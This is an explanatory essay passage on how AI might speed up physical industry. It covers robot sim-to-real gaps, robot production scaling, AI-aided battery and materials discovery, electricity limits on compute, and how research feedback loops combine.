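A simulator can test a robot in seconds, but its physics is never exactly right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many small gaps, each caused by something the simulator reproduces badly. Automatic design makes these gaps a bigger problem. If the simulated floor grips a little too well, a program that tries thousands of designs will tend to find one that depends on the extra grip.

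*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of gap:

- The simulated physics is wrong, for example because it leaves out the way a joint bends.
- The simulated sensors are wrong. Real depth cameras often fail on shiny or transparent surfaces.
- The robot meets objects or situations that its training did not cover.
- The simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a peg that reaches the right depth but would not hold.

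Each kind needs a different remedy. More training on varied objects won't help if the simulator rewards the wrong result. Small errors also build up as a robot moves, because each one changes the situation the robot is in when it chooses its next movement.

During training, Yu and colleagues randomly varied the weight of the blocks, the friction, the length of the rods and even the delay in the wireless connection to compensate for errors in the simulated physics. A controller that works across all these variations is more likely to work with the real values, even though nobody knows them exactly.

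The best measurements of the gap come from *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four leading AI coding agents a stock of toy-like bricks, gears and motors, and asked for robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw. The agents designed each robot and wrote its program, and the researchers hand-built every design that passed in simulation.

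The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in this simulator, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came apart and long frames sagged. One of the agents then asked for simple measurements, such as how much force a joint could take before it gave way. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the assumed load. After the agent corrected the simulator using these measurements and videos of real runs, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality.

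The success rate fell as the obstacles got harder. At the easiest of three levels, agents solved 98% of the tasks in simulation, and 77% of those designs worked when built. At the hardest level the figures were 48% and 42%, so only about a fifth of those tasks initially had a design that worked in the real world. For the two easier levels, the researchers showed the agents videos of the failures and let them redesign the robots once. This raised the share of working designs from 73% to 93%, although the agents had already seen the robots fail on the same course.

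Designing a single robot to cross all ten obstacles was much harder. When agents could design a separate robot for each obstacle, every agent's robots crossed at least nine of the easiest obstacles, but no all-purpose robot crossed more than six. The bridge needed a narrow robot, the wall needed one with a long reach, and the rope needed a light one. In an industrial explosion, specialised machines would be easier to design, but an economy that used them would need far more designs.

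Physical testing was also the slow part. The researchers spent about 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or nearly two hours each, while the agents ran more than 16,000 simulations. Robots that assembled and tested other robots could remove much of this delay.

### Robots that practise by themselves

AI can improve a controller on a real robot, without a simulator. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of two-armed robots. With some human feedback, the agents first wrote programs to reset each task and check whether an attempt had succeeded. They then worked alone, changing the training code, running the robot and studying the results. With several retries allowed, they reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie.

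In these experiments, all three agents could solve a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on a real robot. More robots helped, though less than proportionally. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to master block-pushing from about five hours to two. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's results and less running the robots.

This approach has failed on a longer task at least once. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, a report from the National University of Singapore, Wang (2026) had AI agents spend 123 rounds improving a simulated kitchen robot that was supposed to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents found some missing skills on their own, including looking around for objects out of view, and their changes kept passing tests, but the robot never completed the task. It could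 recognise shelves but often couldn't tell which was the top one. The agents wrote thousands of lines of geometric rules instead of giving it a model that could interpret the instruction.

The task had about fifteen steps, which made it hard to learn from failure. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about one time in five. If the first step works only 10% of the time, nine runs in ten give no information about the other fourteen. Wang found that almost all of the agents' accepted changes concerned the first step. People also had to repair the testing system about twice for every accepted change.

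Wang does not think a more intelligent agent would have solved this, because the tests often described the failure wrongly or couldn't detect an improvement. A superintelligence could presumably build better tests, but it would still need enough attempts to reach the later steps. This matters more for the industrial explosion than the 99% success rate in *ENPIRE* does, because building a factory involves chains of thousands of steps. But a factory can give each robot one short step and check the result before the next.

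### From more robots to better AI

Robots would help AI by building what it runs on, including data centres, power plants and chip factories. In *ENPIRE*, for example, one task was to plug graphics processors into a motherboard, a small part of assembling an AI server.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a network of factories that can reproduce itself as a whole, so an industrial explosion does not require a robot that can copy itself. Some of the factories would make motors, others would make the machines that make motors, and robots would operate all of them. Few of the machines would need to look like people, except at first, when most equipment still has handles and controls for human workers.

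Robots that build robots would not necessarily make compute grow faster at first. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the stock of AI chips can already double in about a year, so an industrial economy that doubled every year would only keep pace. But AI companies have been taking a growing share of the world's money, electricity and factory capacity, and they can't do that forever. Robots could sustain compute growth by making the whole industrial economy grow with it.

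### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought expects the physical economy to speed up later than AI software does, and in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They could wear cameras and headsets so that it can watch what they do, advise them and coordinate the whole site. This requires no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI becomes better than humans at planning.

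Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average, the best firms about three times as much, and people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The estimate is probably too high for heavy industry, because it leaves out the limits set by machines and materials. A steelworks that already runs its furnaces day and night can't make ten times as much steel just by organising its workers better.

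In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number with today's technology, if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

The first method estimates how long factories take to produce as much value as they are worth. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with equipment and buildings worth $5.4 trillion. (Forethought writes "billions", evidently by mistake.) If all that output went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this doubling two to four times as fast, and concludes that it might take a year or less.

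The second method calculates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, powered by batteries or a cable, might do the work of six people and earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Five months is too optimistic, because the robot's price covers only a small share of the factory that made it, and doubling production requires new factories. Forethought raises the figure to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would also replace expensive engineers and managers.

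Both methods are rough. The first treats a dollar's worth of bread as if it could become a dollar's worth of machine tools. Forethought gives the initial doubling time as about a year in its main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix.

The doubling time would then shrink as manufacturers gained experience, because costs tend to fall each time an industry's total production doubles. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of making one halves, which would double their growth rate. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each, so the number of robots would rise 512-fold in five years and three months.

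The third stage is molecular manufacturing, which uses machines small enough to position individual molecules or atoms. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their size through which to take in material. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to rebuild an economy and looks at animals with brains instead. Fruit flies can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

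The comparison with animals shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could design a machine that copies itself as fast and also makes useful products, since fruit flies only make more fruit flies. Robots are the more likely route at first because manufacturers already sell them and can build them from known parts, whereas nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. The second stage could transform the supply of chips and power even if the third never happens.

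### An estimate from input-output tables

Binder (2026), in the AI Frontiers article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the doubling time from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables showing what each industry buys from every other and what equipment and buildings it uses. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate how fast they could all grow together if robots did the work and the industries reinvested everything they made.

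A toy economy with two products shows how the calculation works. Suppose a machine can either build 1.5 new machines a year, each from one tonne of steel, or make three tonnes of steel a year. An economy with 90 machines grows fastest if 60 of them build machines and 30 make steel. The 30 make 90 tonnes of steel, which the other 60 use to build 90 new machines, so the number of machines doubles in a year. With any other split, the economy would run short of steel or have some left over.

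Binder also calculates a doubling time of about a year from the real tables, or "well under two years" with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because new factories would be of little use without workers to run them. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. In the toy economy, this means adding 45 machines instead of 90, or growing 50% a year, which gives the same doubling time.

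Most of the growth would come after a slow start, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools to make them would be scarce. In a simpler model of the transition, Binder finds that the whole economy would need several years for its first doubling. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity supply could therefore limit new data centres for some time after robots had become plentiful.

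The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different methods. Both divide the output of American industry by the capital it uses, so any error in that approach would affect both. Both also assume that robots can already do essentially all the physical work. Binder justifies this by arguing that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot by remote control. People have operated machines remotely since the 1940s, for example to handle radioactive material. This shows that skilled control can make simple hardware useful, but not that AI will soon have that skill.

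### How fast robot production grows today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) measured growth in the production of five kinds of robot. The last column of the table shows how long a thirtyfold rise in yearly production would take if each trend continued.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production | Time for a thirtyfold rise |
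|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 4 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 13.5 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 17 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 40 years |

A thirtyfold rise in humanoid production is a useful benchmark because it would reach the limit of today's parts supply. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year. If nobody else bought any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

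A thirtyfold rise is about five doublings. The average doubling time across the five kinds of robot is about three years, so the rise would take 15 years at that rate. It would take five years with a doubling every year, as Forethought and Binder propose. Their estimates therefore require robot production to double about three times as often as it does on average now.

The average combines robots with very different growth rates. Humanoids would get there in two and a half years on their current trend, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which do most of the useful factory work today, have the slowest growth. Their market is mature, so their slow growth reflects limited demand more than an inability to make them faster.

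Demand for robots would rise if they could suddenly do most manual work. Denain and Rivière looked at how production grew in past emergencies. American production of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. If a similar surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly make five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, up from about 200,000. Output would double every six to eight months, with human workers and no help from superintelligence.

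A small industry, like those in the wartime examples, can grow quickly by taking resources from larger ones. Ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and roughly 100,000 workers to run them, which is little compared with the car industry. Once robot production used most of the world's suitable factories, metals and machine tools, it could grow only as fast as the supply of all three. The wartime examples are weak evidence that yearly doubling could continue in that phase, because no country has ever doubled its entire industrial base every year.

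Construction times show how demanding the later phase would be. Denain and Rivière report that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. If factories take two years to build and capacity has to double every year, there must always be three times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If they take eight months, there need only be about 60% as much under construction as in operation. A yearly doubling is therefore far more plausible if builders everywhere can match China's best times.

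### Mining, parts and dexterity

Binder argues that a shortage of raw materials, which some critics expect, would hardly slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. If minerals cost ten times as much, total costs would rise by about 9%. Oil is an exception, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and Binder estimates that it would double about every two years instead of every year.

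The reply is more convincing about cost than about time. A new mine can take a decade or more to open. Robots might speed up the digging, but finding a deposit, getting permission and building roads and railways would still take a while. Early on, manufacturers could avoid this delay by buying metal that would otherwise go into cars and buildings.

Precision parts such as reducers look like a more immediate limit, though probably a temporary one. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a rise of 10 to 30 times plausible if demand surged. However, each robot could also come to need more reducers. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers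 copied such hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

People disagree about whether robots need such hands. Binder notes that people with split-hook prostheses, which have just two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Factories could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm, so it wouldn't need to grip a screwdriver. This suggests that today's hardware could do much more with better control. But people with those prostheses also have human eyes and judgement, and the fridge experiment failed because that kind of understanding was missing.

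Some tasks may resist automation for years. Binder argues that people could all move to those tasks, as the researchers do in Tadepalli's model. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task quickly. They can start stacking shelves within days, but training enough people to repair the machines that print chips could take longer than building the factories.

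## Inventing batteries and supplying power

A robot without a cable can work only until its battery runs out, and the data centre that runs its AI needs electricity day and night. Better batteries could help with both. But batteries have far less room for improvement than chips or software, and a new design usually needs years of testing before anyone will use it in a million robots.

### How a battery works and how far it could improve

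A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a material that lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons. Charging pulls lithium out of the positive electrode, usually a metal oxide or phosphate, and stores it in the negative one, usually graphite. When the battery is in use, the ions return through the electrolyte, but the electrons have to flow through the robot's motors, which they power.

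The energy in a cell is its voltage times the charge it can move, so the chemistry of each pair of electrodes limits how much energy it can store. A kilogram of lithium iron phosphate can release about 170 ampere-hours of charge, which at 3.3 volts is 561 watt-hours. Storing the lithium it releases takes another 0.46 kg of graphite, so the pair can hold at most about 385 watt-hours per kilogram. The table compares approximate limits with rounded figures for existing cells.

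| Electrodes | Existing cells (Wh/kg) | Limit (Wh/kg) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate and graphite | 160–200 | 385 | Mass production |
| Nickel-rich oxide and graphite | 250–300 | 590 | Mass production |
| Nickel-rich oxide and lithium metal | 400–500 | 1,000 | Prototypes and small series |
| Sulphur and lithium metal | 300–450 | 2,600 | Mostly prototypes |
| Oxygen from the air and lithium metal | No practical cell | 3,500 | Laboratory |

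Existing cells fall well short of these limits, partly because the casing, metal foils and electrolyte add weight. Reaching the lithium–air limit from today's best mass-produced cells would take less than four doublings, compared with about 20 for chips to approach Landauer's limit. A feedback loop that depended on energy per kilogram would soon run out of improvements.

A better battery must also deliver enough power, last for years, be safe and cost little. Improving one of these often makes another worse. Thicker electrodes store more energy, but lithium takes longer to move through them, so the battery charges and discharges more slowly. Lithium metal is much lighter than graphite, but during fast charging it tends to grow needles that can cross the cell and start a fire. Princeton Engineering's *Peering into matter points the way to better batteries* (2026) describes the goal as a safe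 battery that lasts all day and charges fully in minutes.

Electronic Design's *Lithium-Metal Battery Separator Maintains 94% Capacity After 100 Fast Charges* (2026) reports progress on the needles in a laboratory cell that can charge in 15 minutes. If the cell kept losing capacity at that rate, it would fall to 80%, a common definition of the end of a battery's life, after about 350 charges. Lithium iron phosphate cells often last for several thousand charges.

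### Searching 32 million materials in 80 hours

Researchers looking for a new battery material first screen candidates on a computer. They make the most promising ones, build test cells from them, and charge and discharge the cells until they wear out. A manufacturer then has to work out how to make the best material in bulk. These stages can take a long time even for a very successful material. In 1980, a team at Oxford described the positive electrode material later used in the first commercial lithium-ion battery, which Sony started selling in 1991. According to Venkat Viswanathan, a battery researcher quoted in ALCF's *Building AI foundation models to accelerate the discovery of new battery materials*, most of the materials in today's batteries were discovered between 1975 and 1985.

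AI has made the screening much faster. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for a solid electrolyte, which could make batteries safer because it doesn't burn like the usual liquid. The team created 32.6 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. An AI model predicted that about 590,000 would be stable. Further filters removed materials that would conduct electrons, react with the electrodes or cost too much, and slower physics calculations checked the best of the rest. Twenty-three candidates remained, 18 of them with new compositions. The whole process took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

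The laboratory then tried to make four materials. Three attempts produced the same well-known compound. The fourth apparently produced the predicted crystal, in which sodium replaces two-thirds of the lithium. The team had calculated that the crystal's conductivity would be 1.2 × 10^−4 siemens per centimetre at room temperature, but measured only 2.2 × 10^−6 at 100°C. That is about 55 times lower than predicted, even though ions move faster at higher temperatures. The liquid electrolytes in today's batteries conduct thousands of times better.

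Chen and colleagues measured the electrolyte between two pieces of steel. They reported no complete cell but said that tests in batteries were under way. Press reports made the electrolyte sound like a finished battery. Information Age's *How genAI is reinventing lithium batteries* describes a design that charges faster than existing batteries and needs up to 70% less lithium. That figure is close to the two-thirds saved in the electrolyte, but a cell also needs lithium in its electrodes.

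The filters may also have rejected good materials. Most known solid electrolytes would have failed them. The AI model had been trained only on perfectly ordered crystals, although many fast lithium conductors are disordered. A smarter system could have chosen better filters, but it would still have needed someone to measure the conductivity.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

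The largest search of this kind is Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). It used a neural network trained to estimate the energy of a crystal. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds of the same elements would have less energy. The network picked promising candidates, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked them, and the results were added to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of candidates confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

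This is a real feedback loop, but it checks its predictions only with another calculation. It produced 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable when they were also compared with each other, including 528 possible lithium conductors. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These matches show that many of the predictions are sound, but the share that are sound is unknown because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

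Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, plausible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found that each was closely related to a known crystal. About 11% of the 385,000 entries (42,000) contain strongly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which makes them unsuitable for batteries.

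Cheetham and Seshadri's most important objection is that the calculations neglect disorder. They assume absolute zero, where two similar metals can each occupy their own fixed places in the crystal. In a hot furnace, the two metals usually mix at random, and the result is often a material chemists already know. Cheetham and Seshadri still consider the method promising if its developers make more use of chemists' knowledge.

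The same problem affected the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix and heat powders, and software compares the X-ray pattern of each product with the predicted one. If the patterns don't match, the system tries another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

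*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Ordered and disordered versions can have almost the same X-ray pattern, and the automatic analysis had not properly tested the disordered alternative.

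In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They largely concede the dispute about novelty, but not the one about whether the robots made the intended compounds. Part of that second dispute is over definitions, because the team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. Even if the critics are right, a laboratory that prepares and analyses dozens of compounds in 17 days is useful, although its identification of what it has made can't yet be trusted.

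*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which the team tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were new to science. Ten formed disordered versions, and many others separated into several compounds. The team used only one method, melting the ingredients with an electric arc, so another method might have worked for some of the failures.

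By contrast, an earlier group made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, working in a single chemical family that chemists understand well. In another test, on sulphides and selenides, none of 15 candidates formed. If a superintelligence understood all of chemistry as well as people understand the earlier group's chemical family, nine predictions in ten might work instead of one in ten. That would avoid most of the failed furnace runs, but it would not shorten the later stages.

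### Predicting years of wear from a few days

Battery testing is slow because a cell has to wear out before anyone knows how long it lasts. *ALBATROSS* (2025) describes a robotic laboratory that mixes electrolytes and builds coin-sized cells automatically. The paper reports that the main bottleneck was long-term testing, not making the cells.

*Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020), a study led by Stanford researchers, showed how to avoid much of the wait for battery test results. It compared 224 ways to charge a battery to 80% in ten minutes. Charging this fast wears out a cell in about 40 days. With room for 48 cells at a time, testing every method three times would have taken 560 days.

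The team stopped each test after 100 charges, or four days, and used a statistical model to predict the cell's full life. Shortening the tests would alone have cut the total time from 560 days to 56. A second program chose which methods to test next, favouring those that looked good or remained uncertain. The team finished in four rounds, or 16 days, without testing 117 of the 224 methods. Most of the time saved came from shortening each test, and the rest from running fewer tests.

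The 16 days don't include two slow steps. The prediction model was trained on 41 cells that researchers had already run to failure, and the team later ran 45 more to failure to check the results. If each step took about 40 days, the whole project would take around 96 days from scratch, which is still almost six times as fast as testing everything.

The check confirmed the ranking of the methods fairly well, but the predicted lifetimes were somewhat off, probably because the cells had spent different lengths of time in storage. Batteries age in storage as well as in use, and rapid charging can't reproduce the effects of years in storage.

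Five years later, the same idea worked on batteries of the size used in cars. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the lifetimes of 123 large cells from a manufacturer, using data from only the first 50 charges of about half the cells. The average error was 7.2%. They calculate that the method would take 33 days, compared with 1,333 for conventional testing.

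The system first fits a physical model of a battery to each cell's early behaviour. It estimates 14 quantities, such as how easily lithium moves, and how each changes over the first 50 charges. It then looks for the same changes in public data on old batteries whose lifetimes are known. The old batteries were small cylindrical cells with different materials, so the method's success on large cells is good evidence that it can carry over to new designs.

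A new chemistry still needs some prototypes, because the predictions for untested cells rely only on how people will charge and use them. It could also fail in a way that no earlier battery did. Lithium-metal cells, for instance, may work well until a needle of lithium shorts them. A manufacturer could use early predictions to choose a design and start building the factory while long tests continue, as vaccine makers did during the pandemic, but it would risk having to recall the batteries.

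### What reached a cell or a factory in 2025 and 2026

The clearest industrial success so far is a vitamin C additive for iron-chromium flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid and are meant for power grids. In late 2025, an AI agent at the Shanghai AI Laboratory searched hundreds of thousands of substances for additives and ranked vitamin C first. According to *AI提出给电池加维生素C* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, the researchers were sceptical until their experiments confirmed that vitamin C worked. They then used AI to adjust the rest of the recipe.

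By November 2026, storage stations in two Chinese provinces were using the new liquid. It raised their capacity by 5% and cell efficiency by 3.5%, and cut costs by 20%. The liquid went from a suggestion to use in working stations in about a year, much faster than is usual for a battery material.

Development was so fast partly because it skipped the hardest stages. Factories already make vitamin C in bulk, and the battery it was added to already worked. The stations have run for only a short time, though, and grid batteries should last for decades. AI can probably find more improvements of this kind quickly, because there are many cheap chemicals that nobody has tried in a battery. Developing a new electrode material would take longer.

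AI has also improved electrolytes in laboratory cells. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reviews a project in which software chose the mixtures to test. After three rounds, simple test cells lasted about three times as long. Complete cells made with the first eight mixtures kept 58% of their capacity after 100 charges on average, and those made with the best five mixtures of a later round kept 84%. This comparison exaggerates the gain because it includes the whole first batch but only the best of the later one. Keeping 84% after 100 charges is also far too low for a commercial battery.

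Some companies say they are further along. SES AI's *Introducing Six AI-Discovered Material Breakthroughs Across Multiple Applications* describes six electrolytes, for products from cars to robots, as ready for mass production. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't mean the electrolytes are already used in large numbers of batteries.

Most other results are still at an early stage. *AI discovers five new materials for post lithium batteries* (Gülen, 2025), for example, reports five candidates from an AI search. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that predictions now outnumber the materials people can make by orders of magnitude, and that automated laboratories have not greatly changed the overall rate of discovery. For manufacturing, *Accelerating the Battery Revolution* (2026) lists scattered production data and a lack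 of good datasets among the main barriers to using AI. Battery makers could fix both without a superintelligence, but only if they were willing to collect and share the data.

### What a better battery does for a robot

Take a robot with a 2 kWh battery that draws 500 watts. It works for four hours per charge, and doubling the battery gives it eight. This sounds like twice as much work, but a battery that holds twice as much also takes twice as long to charge from the same charger. The useful quantity is the share of the day the robot spends working:

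Share of time working = working time / (working time + charging time + time lost per stop)

With a 1 kW charger, the smaller battery gives four hours of work for every two hours of charging, and the larger one gives eight for every four, so the robot works two-thirds of the time in both cases. A bigger battery helps only by reducing the number of stops. The table assumes that each stop wastes ten minutes on top of the charging time, and that swapping the battery takes three minutes in total. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that can change its own battery in about three minutes.

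| Way of recharging | Working time with 2 kWh | Working time with 4 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW charger | 65% | 66% |
| 8 kW fast charger | 91% | 92% |
| Battery swap | 98.8% | 99.4% |

For a robot that swaps batteries, doubling the capacity adds about 0.6% to its working time, an elasticity of roughly 0.01. If a robot can't swap batteries, faster charging helps much more than extra capacity, but even instant charging would be slightly worse than swapping because the robot would still lose ten minutes at each stop. Factory robots that stay in one place can use a power cable.

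Longer life and lower cost wouldn't help much either. A robot that works all year uses about 4,400 kWh, so two batteries used in turn would each go through about 1,100 charges. If they last 3,000 charges and cost $150 per kWh, replacing them costs around $220 a year. Forethought's example robot does work worth $240,000 a year, so free batteries would hardly change the economics. A short battery life would be more of a nuisance, since the lithium-metal cell that might last 350 charges would need replacing about every four months.

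Batteries can supply the power the robot needs for ordinary work. Its 2 kWh battery contains about 10 kg of cells, which have to deliver only 50 watts per kilogram. A commercial cell described in Chemical Industry Digest's *EAS Batteries Introduces Ultra-High-Power Cell Using Asahi Kasei’s Advanced Acetolyte™ Electrolyte* can deliver 2,550 watts per kilogram continuously.

Making batteries lighter would be more useful. Cells that stored twice as much energy per kilogram would make this robot 5 kg lighter, so it could carry more. Drones would benefit most, because they spend most of their energy staying in the air. Electric trucks and diggers could also work longer at remote mines where there is no good place to charge or swap batteries. Better batteries might speed up construction and mining somewhat, but they probably couldn't double the output of a robot workforce that already works around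 the clock.

### How far electricity limits compute

Electricity has a more direct effect on AI. When power is scarce, the compute a company can run equals its power supply multiplied by the computation its chips do per watt. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company's main problem was now finding buildings with power for its chips, rather than getting the chips. A year later, OpenAI's first chip was working, but the company was still negotiating over the 300-megawatt data centre for it.

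The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI, but there are too few places where a company can get hundreds of megawatts soon. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. If the stock of compute doubles every year and chips become twice as efficient every two years, power use doubles every two years. At that rate, data centres would go from 1.5% to 12% of today's supply in about six years.

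Compute would still grow if power for AI grew more slowly. Binder expects an automated economy to take about four years to double its electricity generation for the first time. If AI got only its existing share of that electricity, its power supply would double in four years while its chips became four times as efficient, so compute would grow eightfold instead of sixteenfold. AI could also take a larger share by outbidding other users, and better algorithms would get more capability out of the same electricity.

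### What storage can and cannot fix

Batteries store electricity rather than generate it, but they can still help to power data centres, because grids are built to meet the highest demand of the year and have spare capacity most of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users accepted cuts totalling 0.25% of their yearly electricity. A data centre with enough batteries could keep running through those cuts, and it might be connected to the grid years earlier. Batteries can also absorb the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop calculating together.

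A longer gap requires more storage. The table shows how much storage a 300-megawatt data centre would need and what it would cost, assuming an installed battery costs $150 per kWh.

| Gap to cover | Storage needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of peak demand | 1,200 MWh | $180 million |
| A 16-hour night without solar power | 4,800 MWh | $720 million |
| A week without sun or wind | 50,400 MWh | $7.6 billion |

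A data centre of this size probably costs more than $10 billion including its chips. Batteries to cover the peak therefore add less than 2% to the cost, and companies can already buy them. A 20% saving like that of the Chinese flow batteries would cut only $36 million. On batteries that could last through a dark and windless week, it would cut $1.5 billion, but a gas generator would probably still be cheaper. Better batteries would matter most if they became cheap enough to store electricity for many days. A data centre could then run on solar power alone, without waiting for a grid connection or a gas turbine.

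### How quickly AI could add power

New power plants and power lines take years to complete. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from a grid connection request to operation. AI can do some of the work that takes up that time, such as simulating how a new plant would affect the grid and preparing permit applications.

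Suppose a project takes five years, with a year of studies and paperwork, then a year of waiting for decisions, a year and a half to get transformers and other equipment, and a year and a half of construction. If AI does the paperwork almost instantly, the project still takes four years. If the company also orders the equipment while it waits for the decisions, the total falls to three. Robots that build twice as fast would bring it down to two years and three months. To shorten the project further, the equipment has to arrive sooner, which means expanding the factories that make it.

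Permits are harder to predict. AI could help an agency read an application in a day, but laws often give the public a fixed period to object, and opponents can use AI to write more and better objections. A government that regarded AI as urgent could shorten these periods or exempt some sites, but that is a political decision that better technology doesn't guarantee.

Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own power. xAI did this with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. But by 2025 turbine makers had order backlogs of several years, so this option works best for a few early buyers. Solar panels are easier to make in large numbers, and robots could install them, though they take up a lot of land.

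A superintelligence might also invent better ways to generate electricity. Solar panels have little room to improve, since good ones convert about 23% of sunlight and a panel with a single light-absorbing material can't exceed about 33%. Tandem panels, which combine two materials, could go higher. Fusion could offer far more, but its developers would have to build test reactors, learn how the materials hold up under years of radiation, and then build the plants. For the first few years, AI could probably add more power by speeding up the approval, manufacture and installation of known technology than by inventing something new.

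## How the loops combine and how fast progress could become

Individually, most of the loops look too weak or too slow to produce rapid acceleration. Software was probably still below its threshold in late 2026, better chips take years to arrive in large numbers, and better batteries would add little to a robot's working day. But the loops strengthen one another. Better software can design better chips, which can run more of the software that does research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled research as a network of fields linked in this way in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They found that growth can accelerate if the loops are strong enough in combination, even if each would fade on its own.

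### Two weak loops that accelerate together

Suppose that software and hardware affect each other's progress as follows. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Change | New software progress | New hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves by 1% | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Hardware improves by 1% | +0.5% | +0.6% |

By the single-loop test, software progress (0.7) and hardware progress (0.6) would each fade if the other stood still, because both values are below 1.

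Now suppose software improves by 10% and hardware by 8%. New software progress rises by 7% because of the better software and 4% because of the better hardware, or 11% in total. New hardware progress rises by 4% because of the better software and 4.8% because of the better hardware, or 8.8% in total. Each field's increase is 1.1 times its initial improvement, so both fields speed up.

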